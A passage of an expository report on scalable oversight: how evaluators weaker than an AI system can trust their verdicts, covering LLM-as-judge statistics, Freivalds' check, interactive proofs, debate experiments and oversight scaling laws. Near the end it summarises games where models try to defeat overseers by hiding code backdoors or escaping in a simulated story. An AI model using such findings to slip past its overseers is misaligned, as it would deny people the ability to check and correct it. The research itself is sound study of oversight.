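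Nothing in those figures looks wrong. Some failures of independence can be detected because they produce impossible results, such as an accuracy above 100%. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes a version for three classifiers that can raise an alarm when their errors are correlated. In one of its tests, however, the results looked plausible but were badly wrong. The method estimated that 21% of the items belonged to one of the two classes, when the true share was 40%.

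## What a verdict is worth when the evaluator may be the weaker party

An evaluator who can't tell whether she is weaker than the system she is evaluating still has to decide how much to trust her own verdicts. Suppose a system gets 70 out of 100 answers right, and a judge passes 90% of those, or 63. A strong judge that passes only 20% of wrong answers would also pass 6 of the 30 wrong ones, while a weak judge that passes 70% of them would pass 21.

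| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 20% | 70% |
| All answers passed | 69% | 84% |
| Passed answers that are right | 91% | 75% |
| Failed answers that are right | 23% | 44% |

These figures follow from Bayes' rule. If $b$ is the share of the system's answers that are right, $t$ the true acceptance rate and $f$ the false acceptance rate, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{tb}{tb+f(1-b)}.$$

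A pass from the weak judge raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to only 75%. When the judge fails an answer, the answer is still right 44% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator thinks she is equally likely to resemble either of the two judges. Her expected false acceptance rate is 45%, so an answer she passes is right with probability $0.63/0.765$, or 82%. That is slightly below the midpoint of the strong judge's 91% and the weak judge's 75%, because the weak judge passes more answers, so each pass makes it a little more likely that she resembles the weak one. The 82% fairly summarizes what she knows, but it is too low if she resembles the strong judge and too high if she resembles the weak one.

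### Why the pass rate doesn't settle it

If the evaluator knew that the system was right 70% of the time, she could work out which judge she was by counting her passes, since the strong judge passes 69% of answers and the weak one 84%. But the system's accuracy is what she is trying to find out. Her pass rate is

$$A=tb+f(1-b),$$

and different values of $b$ and $f$ can produce the same $A$. The strong judge would also pass 84% of answers if the system were right about 91% of the time, and then 98% of the answers it passed would be right.

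So a record of 84 passes in 100 could come from a weak judge and a mediocre system or from a strong judge and an excellent one. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any system that was right more than 80% of the time, it would have to add them only if the second explanation were true. Marking 10,000 answers would give the evaluator a more precise pass rate, but both explanations would still fit it. If she knows nothing about her acceptance rates, she can't learn anything about the system from the figure, because a judge that passed 84% of answers at random would get the same figure for every system.

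### What a sample with known answers costs

To tell the two judges apart, experts can establish the ground truth for some of the system's answers, a process called labelling, and count how many of the wrong ones the evaluator passed. Ten wrong answers are enough. The strong judge passes two of them on average, and the weak judge seven. If an evaluator concludes that she is the strong judge when she passes four or fewer, and the weak judge otherwise, she will be mistaken less than 5% of the time, whichever judge she is.

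Most of the expert time goes into finding the wrong answers. To find ten, experts have to label about 33 answers if the system is right 70% of the time, and about 333 if it is right 97% of the time. The graders of the Olympiad proofs needed 90 minutes per solution. At that rate, the labeling would take about 50 hours for the weaker system and 500 for the stronger one. Planting errors takes less time, but a judge may catch planted errors and still miss the system's own.

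Once the evaluator has estimates of her two acceptance rates, she can turn her pass rate into an estimate of the system's accuracy by solving the last equation for $b$:

$$b=\frac{A-f}{t-f}.$$

For the weak judge this gives $(0.84-0.70)/(0.90-0.70)=0.70$, which is correct. But because the denominator is small, a small error in either rate can change the result substantially. If she had estimated her false acceptance rate at 65% instead of 70%, she would have put the system's accuracy at 76%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that uses estimates of both rates, and finds that it is more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of the two rates and the system's accuracy.

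*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that anyone who measures a judge's acceptance rates once and reuses them for later systems has to justify it, because the rates may differ between systems. False acceptance rates in particular tend to rise with the strength of the system. Suppose that an evaluator measured a false acceptance rate of 20% on last year's system, and that it has risen to 70% with this year's more convincing one, while she still accepts 90% of correct answers. If this year's system is right 70% of the time, she will pass 84% of its answers, and the formula with the old false acceptance rate will give an estimate of 91% for how often it is right.

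### How many labels a judge can save

When experts have labelled a random sample of answers, the evaluator can estimate the system's accuracy from those labels without using the judge. With 100 labels and a system that is right 70% of the time, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The judge is worth using only if its cheap verdicts on thousands of other answers make the estimate more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much the judge can help.

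They assume a small random sample of answers that has both labels and verdicts, and a much larger one that has only verdicts. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. With the weak judge, it might go like this:

1. The judge passes 84% of the large sample.
2. In the small sample, the judge passes 82 of 100 answers, but the labels show that only 69 are right. The judge is therefore 13 points too generous.
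3. The estimate is 84% minus 13 points, or 71%.

This gives the right result on average, however biased the judge is. But the 13 points are estimated from 100 answers, and with the weak judge that estimate varies more from sample to sample than the share of right answers does, so the evaluator would do better to discard the verdicts. A refined version of the method avoids this problem by giving the verdicts less weight when they provide little information about which answers are right.

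How much the verdicts can add depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. At best, each label does the work of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\quad\text{labels, where}\quad \rho^2=\frac{b(1-b)(t-f)^2}{A(1-A)}.$$

For the strong judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.48, so 100 labels combined with its verdicts give an estimate as precise as one from at most 193 labels alone. For the weak judge, $\rho^2$ is about 0.06, and the equivalent is at most 107 labels, even if the judge marks a million more answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the labels and verdicts.

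Their main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers are, though at least half the time. For such a judge $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the verdicts can at most double the value of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove this by maximising $\rho^2$ over each quantity in turn. For a judge that passes right answers more readily than wrong ones, there is a shorter argument:

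1. A judge that passed everything would make one mistake for each of the system's wrong answers. A real judge avoids one of these mistakes whenever it fails a wrong answer, and makes a new one whenever it fails a right answer. So if it makes at least as many mistakes as the system, at least half of the answers it fails are right.
2. For verdicts of pass and fail, $\rho^2$ is the product of two differences. One is the probability that a passed answer is right minus the probability that a failed answer is right. The other is $t-f$.
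3. A failed answer is right with probability at least one half, so the first difference is at most one half. The other is at most one, so the product is at most one half.

The requirement that the judge be right at least half the time excludes cases such as a judge that is always wrong, whose verdicts would be perfectly informative because one could reverse them.

The table of ten answers at the start of the report is exactly on the boundary. The evaluator got six verdicts right, the system got six answers right, and one of the two answers the evaluator failed was right. An evaluator can therefore find out which side of the boundary she is on by having experts check only the answers she failed. If at least half of them are right, she would have made no more mistakes by passing everything.

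When a judge marks yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, its verdicts are right exactly as often as its answers, so the theorem directly compares the judge's competence with the system's. On other tasks, it compares how accurately the judge marks answers with how accurately the system produces them, and a judge may meet the standard because marking is easier. But the standard rises with the system's accuracy. If a system is right 97% of the time, the judge's verdicts have to be right more than 97% of the time to escape the limit.

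A judge nearly doubles the effective number of labels only in rather special conditions. Suppose a system gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge marks all 10 wrong answers as wrong, along with 10 right ones. Then 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts estimate the system's accuracy as precisely as nearly 200 labels alone. The judge in this example catches every error, which few judges of strong systems do.

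### When the system is right wherever the judge is

An earlier version of the paper, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), proves a tighter limit for a particularly bad case. Each question has two possible answers, the judge marks by comparing the system's answer with its own, and the system gets right every question the judge gets right. Whenever the system is wrong, the judge therefore has the same wrong answer and passes the mistake. If the judge is right more than half the time, 100 labels combined with its verdicts are at most as useful as about 112 labels alone.

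Such a judge also ranks systems in reverse. Suppose the judge answers 70% of the questions correctly, and two systems answer 80% and 90% correctly, including all the questions the judge gets right. The weaker system agrees with the judge on that 70% and on the 20% where both give the same wrong answer, so it scores 90%. The better system shares only 10% of the judge's wrong answers, so it scores 80%. Dorner and colleagues illustrate the problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They created imaginary improved versions of Claude Sonnet by turning some of its wrong answers into right ones, and used GPT-4's answers as the key. Using Llama-3-70B's answers as the key also badly disturbed the ranking of the ten best real models, although that judge was right on 79% of the questions.

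A judge can be much weaker than this and still rank systems correctly. In another test, the researchers made an artificial judge that gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly, because its mistakes did not depend on which system it was marking. For ranking, a judge's weakness matters less than whether its errors favour some systems over others.

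Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's rate of agreement with experts, which people often cite in its defense, is not enough to justify relying on it. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time may overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only systems that differ by more than 30 points. A judge can also have high agreement when its verdicts contain no information. If a system is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts are right 82% of the time and its pass rate is correct.

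### Does the limit hold in practice?

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench. On MMLU they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges, and calculated the greatest possible gain from the correlation between each judge's marks and the true ones. The judges doubled the value of the labels only when the strongest models marked Llama-2-7B, a far weaker system. The gain was often well below double, even for systems somewhat weaker than the judge. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and the majority view of human experts as the truth, the gain sometimes approached double but never reached it.

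The savings grew a little when the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, gave a probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict. They stayed below a factor of two when the system being evaluated was the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and slightly exceeded two when it was Llama-3-70B. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to such probabilities and also cover judges that are better than the system. With prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can at most quadruple the value of the labels.

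The models in these tests are about two years old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use. It allows larger savings where judging is much easier than producing, or where there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator. It also assumes that the answers to label are chosen at random. Dividing the answers into groups and sampling from each instead rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for the strongest systems. The theorem applies to people as well as models, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than a system, their opinions add little to labels from experts.

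### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

The factor-of-two limit applies when the evaluator has to learn the judge's acceptance rates from the labels. If she knew both rates exactly, the limit would disappear, because she could convert the pass rate into the system's accuracy. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this case. By that formula, 10,000 further verdicts from the weak judge make 100 labels as informative as 725, instead of 107.

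Nobody knows the acceptance rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues propose assuming only that each rate lies within a range. Their method looks for the system accuracy and the acceptance rates, within those ranges, that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. The ranges can come from related tasks or from the labelled sample itself.

In experiments that took the ranges from the labelled sample, the method reduced average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that first divided the answers into groups reduced it by up to about 23% on a set of toxic comments, and by more than 30% on a set of unsafe chatbot replies when labels were scarce. These gains are modest, perhaps because ranges drawn from the labels add no outside knowledge. In both experiments the judge was a much larger model than the system, so the results don't show how well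 the method works when the judge is weaker.

The method requires the evaluator to assume that the ranges contain the true rates. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which she fixes each rate at a single value. If the values are wrong, the estimate stays wrong however much data she collects. With little data, it may still be more accurate than an estimate made without the assumption, because the assumption removes more random error than it adds bias. With enough data, she would do better to assume nothing. Which rate matters more depends on how often the system fails. If it fails 5% of the time, an error of one percentage point in the true acceptance rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as the same error in the false acceptance rate, because the system gives 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

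If an evaluator may be weaker than the system she is testing, the doubtful step is taking the ranges from elsewhere. Ranges from earlier systems will be wrong if the new system's mistakes are harder to see, which is what she is worried about.

### Learning that one may be outmatched

An evaluator can learn about her own reliability, as well as about the system, from a labelled sample. Suppose a teacher judges a proof sound, then learns that she passed seven of ten flawed proofs last month. She has learned about her own judgment, not directly about this proof. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence and disagree about how, if at all, it should change her belief that the proof is sound.

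*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) sets out the main positions with an example. An AI agent reads the code of a software library and correctly infers that attackers can exploit one of its functions. A second evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator hasn't found a specific error, and its warning is mistaken in this case, but the agent can't know that.

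Agolli attributes to David Christensen and others the view that the warning takes away the agent's justification, so the agent should give up its conclusion or at least become less confident. Christensen adds a principle he calls Independence. Someone whose belief is challenged shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind that belief to assess the challenge. Without such a rule, an evaluator could dismiss any evidence that she was outmatched. She could count every answer she had marked wrong as the system's mistake and conclude that the system was weaker.

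Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that a misleading warning need not destroy the agent's justification. The code hasn't changed, so it still supports the agent's conclusion, while the warning supports the separate judgement that the agent reasoned poorly. So the agent may be justified in believing both that the function is unsafe and that this belief is unjustified.

Critics object that this combination, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia, is irrational. It would be strange for the teacher to say, "The proof is sound, but I have no good reason to think so." If she believed both, she could infer that her evidence happened to be misleading about this proof, and could then explain away every warning the same way. Michael Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is never rational, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Christensen in cases like this one. He holds that a reasoner can't be rationally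 mistaken about what rationality requires, and so should keep the well-supported conclusion and reject the misleading warning.

Lasonen-Aarnio also asks which general habit would serve a person best, and her answer brings her closer to Christensen in practice. Someone who ignores every credible warning will do worse than someone who heeds them all, because most credible warnings are accurate. Heeding only the accurate ones would be better still, but she thinks people normally can't, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect. So she can criticise someone for keeping a belief despite a warning, even if the belief remains justified.

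An evaluator who knows her acceptance rates can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence to give up. If she thought she was the strong judge and learns that she is the weak one, her confidence in a passed answer should fall from 91% to 75%, but not to 50%, because the system's own record still supports the answer. This doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because the 75% is an average over all the answers that such a judge would pass, while Lasonen-Aarnio's claim concerns a particular case in which the evaluator's reasoning happened to be good.

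If the system is more reliable than the evaluator, she might adopt its answers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a user should weigh the output of a demonstrably superior AI system together with her own reasons, rather than let it replace them. He thinks this keeps people from losing their expertise and gives them grounds for continuing to oversee the system.

The example of the two judges supports Lange up to a point. The weak judge's verdicts let it separate answers with a 75% chance of being right from answers with a 44% chance, instead of giving every answer a 70% chance. But if at least half of the answers it failed were right, and it had to call each answer right or wrong, it should call those right too, and would always agree with the system. Dorner and colleagues' theorem has the same boundary. Beyond it, a failing verdict may still help show which answers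 most need checking, but it no longer justifies ruling against the system.

### Can an AI agent do better than heed every warning?

Lasonen-Aarnio's argument depends on a claim about human limits, and Agolli argues that AI agents may not share them. The process that determines whether an agent keeps a conclusion may use an internal signal that the agent can't use when it assesses its own reasoning. He cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained classifiers on a model's internal states. On one set of questions, a classifier scored 0.85 at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessments and 0.5 for guessing.

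Agolli illustrates the consequences with 1,000 conclusions, each of which has received a warning. Nine in ten warnings are accurate, so only 100 of the conclusions come from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and discarding one scores nothing. An agent that heeds every warning scores 0, and one that ignores them all scores −800.

Now suppose that the agent keeps a conclusion only when its internal signal is present, while its self-assessment relies on a separate, fallible check.

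| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | favourable | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
| present | unfavourable | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
| absent | favourable | 2 | 19 | gives up | approves |
| absent | unfavourable | 3 | 836 | gives up | rejects |

The agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. It is akratic in the 101 cases in the second row, where it keeps conclusions that it judges unjustified. If its designers forced it to give these up, its score would fall to 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 in the second row because those are the cases where it disagrees with a better-informed process.

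An evaluator's overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. The weak judge's verdicts are right 72% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when it marks the system's answer wrong, and only 30% of the time when the system's answer is actually wrong.

Agolli also argues that the conflict alone doesn't show whether to correct the agent's conclusion or its self-assessment. In another of his examples, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same number and concludes that someone paid an invoice twice, although the numbers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment is rightly negative, and the agent should drop the conclusion. Training an agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments always agree could therefore make it worse, since it might learn to approve whatever it had already concluded.

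The argument establishes only a possibility. Agolli acknowledges that no study has found an agent with this structure. Existing experiments test for signals of whether an answer is correct, but his argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, which must still work after a credible warning.

The signal would also have to be very good. When 90% of warned conclusions are unsound and the points are equal, keeping one raises the expected score only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning. Agolli's imaginary signal is 19 times as likely. The strong judge is 4.5 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one, and the weak judge about 1.3 times. If those rates held among answers with such a warning, an answer that the strong judge passed would have a 33% chance of being right, and one that the weak judge passed about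 12%. So an evaluator can't dismiss a warning this strong merely because the answer still looks right to her. She would first need to show, on a sample with known answers, that she could tell which warnings were mistaken.

An evaluator can respond to a warning by checking her verdict instead of ignoring the warning or reversing the verdict. Agolli supposes that verifying a conclusion before reporting it deducts a fifth of a point. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 13 points, and verifying them first would earn 36.8, because it would stop the 44 unsound ones. For the 39 that the self-assessment approved, verification would lose more points than it saved. Where no check is available, Agolli suggests that the agent mark its finding as contested or put off any action it could not undo.

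## Procedures that let a weaker evaluator check a stronger system

An evaluator can sometimes get reliable verdicts without knowing how her ability compares with the system's. For certain calculations, mathematicians have proved that a few simple steps will expose almost any wrong answer, no matter how capable the system that produced it. Researchers have tried to extend this idea to ordinary questions by having AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, with mixed results.

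### Checking a product without computing it

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns by the usual method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, because, as *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, the product has $n^2$ entries and each needs $n$ of them. With 1,000 rows, that is a billion. In 1977 the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds presented a cheaper way to check a claimed product, which *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) describes as one of the most popular examples of the power of randomness in computing. Suppose a system claims that $A$ times $B$ is $C$:

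1. The evaluator tosses a coin $n$ times and writes the results as a column $r$ of zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies $B$ by $r$, and then $A$ by the result.
3. She multiplies $C$ by $r$. If the two columns she has obtained differ, $C$ is wrong.

Take a small case in which the last entry of the claimed product should be 50:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

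If both coins give 1, the evaluator gets 41 and 93 from $A$ and $B$, but 41 and 94 from $C$, so she catches the error. She also catches it if only the second coin gives 1. If the second coin gives 0, she misses it, because the faulty entry never enters the calculation. So she has an even chance of catching this error in one run.

The check always passes a correct product, and *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) shows that it passes a wrong one at most half the time. Let $D$ be the difference between the true product and $C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a non-zero entry $d$ in some column $j$. With the other coins fixed, changing the $j$th coin from 0 to 1 changes one entry of $Dr$ by $d$, so that entry is zero for at most one of the coin's two values. The check catches the error whenever the entry isn't zero.

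If the evaluator repeats the check 20 times with new coin tosses, her chance of missing a wrong product is less than one in a million. Each run needs three multiplications of a matrix by a column, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2017) notes. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 runs take about 60 million multiplications of individual numbers, or 6% of the work of computing the product.

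The error rate depends only on the coin tosses, so it holds for every wrong matrix, as long as the system hands over $C$ before the evaluator tosses the coins. A language model's false acceptance rate, by contrast, tends to rise as the systems it judges get stronger. Fixed checks don't give this guarantee either. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* discusses an older method that compares fixed checksums and misses infinitely many patterns of error, even in 2 × 2 matrices.

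An evaluator who uses Freivalds' check also doesn't need a labelled sample. She knows from the proof that her true acceptance rate is 100% and her false acceptance rate is almost zero, so the share of products she passes almost equals the share that are correct.

However, Freivalds' check has a narrow range, because it helps the evaluator only when multiplying the matrices takes much more work than checking the product. *Maverick* (2026) points out that if the task is to multiply a matrix by a single column, the check takes about as much work as the multiplication itself, so the evaluator might as well do the task.

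### Program checkers and interactive proofs

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea to what they called program checkers. A checker receives a problem and a program's answer to it, and may run the program on other problems it chooses. With high probability, it must pass a program that is always right and report a fault if the answer it received is wrong. It must also do much less work of its own than the known methods of solving the problem, so it can't just solve the problem again.

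Interactive proofs extend this to a conversation in which a system tries to convince an evaluator of a claim. They have two defining properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a system that follows the rules will almost certainly convince the evaluator. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no system, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing her.

In a standard example, a colour-blind evaluator has two balls that look the same to her, and a system claims that they have different colours. She shows the system one ball in each hand, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the system can't tell the balls apart, it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

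If the system succeeds, the evaluator has learned that it can tell apart two balls that she can't. Mahran describes this kind of clue, but here the evaluator can also grade the replies, because she remembers which ball is in which hand. She still doesn't know that the balls differ in colour, since the system might have noticed a scratch.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This class of problems, called PSPACE, includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

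The evaluator must be able to state the claim precisely enough to turn it into a calculation. She can do this for a sum or a position in Go, but not for the claim that a research plan is sensible. The system must also be able to produce the proof, which may be far harder than giving the right answer, so its answer may still be right even if it fails to convince her.

### Two systems and a judge

Debate is an attempt to extend this approach to claims in ordinary language. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems, each trying to win, answer a question and take turns making short statements to a human judge, who then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

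Irving and colleagues illustrate this with Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by a champion program is good, but she can have a second copy of the program play against the first until the game ends, and then count the score.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink a question. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a system called Alice claims that there are 78,499:

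1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to her total. At least one of them must be wrong.
2. Her opponent, Bob, points to a half whose figure is wrong, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.
3. After about 20 divisions, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge checks it.

The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. She doesn't need to know how many primes there are, or how much more capable Alice and Bob are than she is. But the method depends on Bob being competent, because if he picks a half whose count is right, Alice can defend it and win even if her total is wrong.

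Irving and colleagues prove that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE with a judge that works in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A judge that checks a single system's answer without a debate can handle only problems in NP, whose solutions come with a proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists think NP is smaller than PSPACE.

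The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes, that the designer can choose this procedure to suit the problem, and that both debaters play perfectly. It therefore doesn't show that a given person or language model is a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can settle whether debate works with people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later reduced the number of steps the honest debater needs, which could grow exponentially with the size of the question in the original version, to a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent that takes exponentially many.

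Debate can help an evaluator who doesn't know her own limits, because it continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, the judge may think Bali is obviously better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob may then reply that a faster passport service exists. The judge therefore doesn't have to recognise that she has overlooked something, provided that a debater recognises it and can explain it to her.

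In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. The program then judged debates between an honest debater and a liar, who both saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the judge's evidence was always accurate.

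### Language models as judges of debates

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the first broad test of debate on language models. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated two-answer questions from nine datasets, with one answer right and the other wrong. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models, the weakest being Gemma 7B. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer, and with letting the judge answer alone.

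| Type of question | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| About an article that only the debaters could read | better | better, except for Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | better | better for GPT-3.5; no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0; worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| About images, judged only by Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | no clear difference |

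Debate helped most when the judge lacked information, but even then every judge did better if it could read the article itself. Debate helped little when the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill, as is usual for a weak evaluator. Beating consultancy is a low standard because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it believed. In consultancy, the judge tended to agree with the model whether the model was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, the judge was much better at noticing when the model was wrong, but somewhat less likely to agree when it was right.

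These models are now old. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They had a model solve programming problems or visual puzzles and argue for its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They scored the judge by averaging two F1 scores, one for passing right answers and one for failing wrong ones, so a judge that passed everything would score badly.

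| Model that solved and criticised | Judge | Problems each could solve alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
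| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

A large gap in ability did not prevent debate from working. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles but still gained 14 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

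A single statement from the critic helped as much as multiple rounds did. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic judges better than the judge does and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. An evaluator could run these tests without knowing whether she or the system is better at solving the problems, but she would need problems with known answers. The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairs and the two conditions always held or failed together.

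Some judges may do better when the advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A consensus is easier to follow than a debate, but neither adviser will point out a mistake that both make.

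### People as judges of debates

The newest experiment suggests that people benefit from debate more reliably than weak language models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side did not improve.

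Even 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But verdicts given with more confidence after reading the debate were more often right. In a larger group that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An evaluator could therefore keep her confident verdicts and send the others elsewhere, although with a threshold of 85 she would keep only about a quarter of her verdicts.

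Among the language models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debates to 90% after them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Irving and colleagues had worried that a judge might keep a false belief whatever the debaters said. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false general beliefs about the topics, its accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% after them. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%.

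### How success falls as the gap widens

If an evaluator knew how quickly a procedure fails as systems get stronger, she could decide in advance whether to rely on it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. If the overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

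$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give a chance of 50%. An opponent rated 400 points higher leaves the overseer one chance in eleven.

Each model received two ratings per game, one for each side. Engels and colleagues related these to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected game ratings to stay flat among models too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again among models that had mastered the game.

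They used the fitted lines to estimate how well nested oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a gap of 400 points in general rating, using the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
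|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right answer after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Oversight appeared to succeed much more often in Debate than in the other games, but a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time. Success generally fell as the capability gap between the overseer and the system grew. The figures are extrapolated from fitted lines rather than observed in a chain of models overseeing one another.

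An evaluator could use such lines to estimate her chances against a system she hasn't yet faced. She would need her own general rating, the system's, and a record of games whose true results are known, but she wouldn't have to rely on her sense of her own ability. However, the system's general rating comes from people's votes on its answers, and those people may also be unable to judge the answers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like. The lines may also bend outside the range of models that have played.

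In debates on one set of questions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed. On another set, both judges' and debaters' ratings were mostly flat. If the first pattern held generally, a judge could predict its accuracy from its own rating alone.

### A benchmark without an answer key

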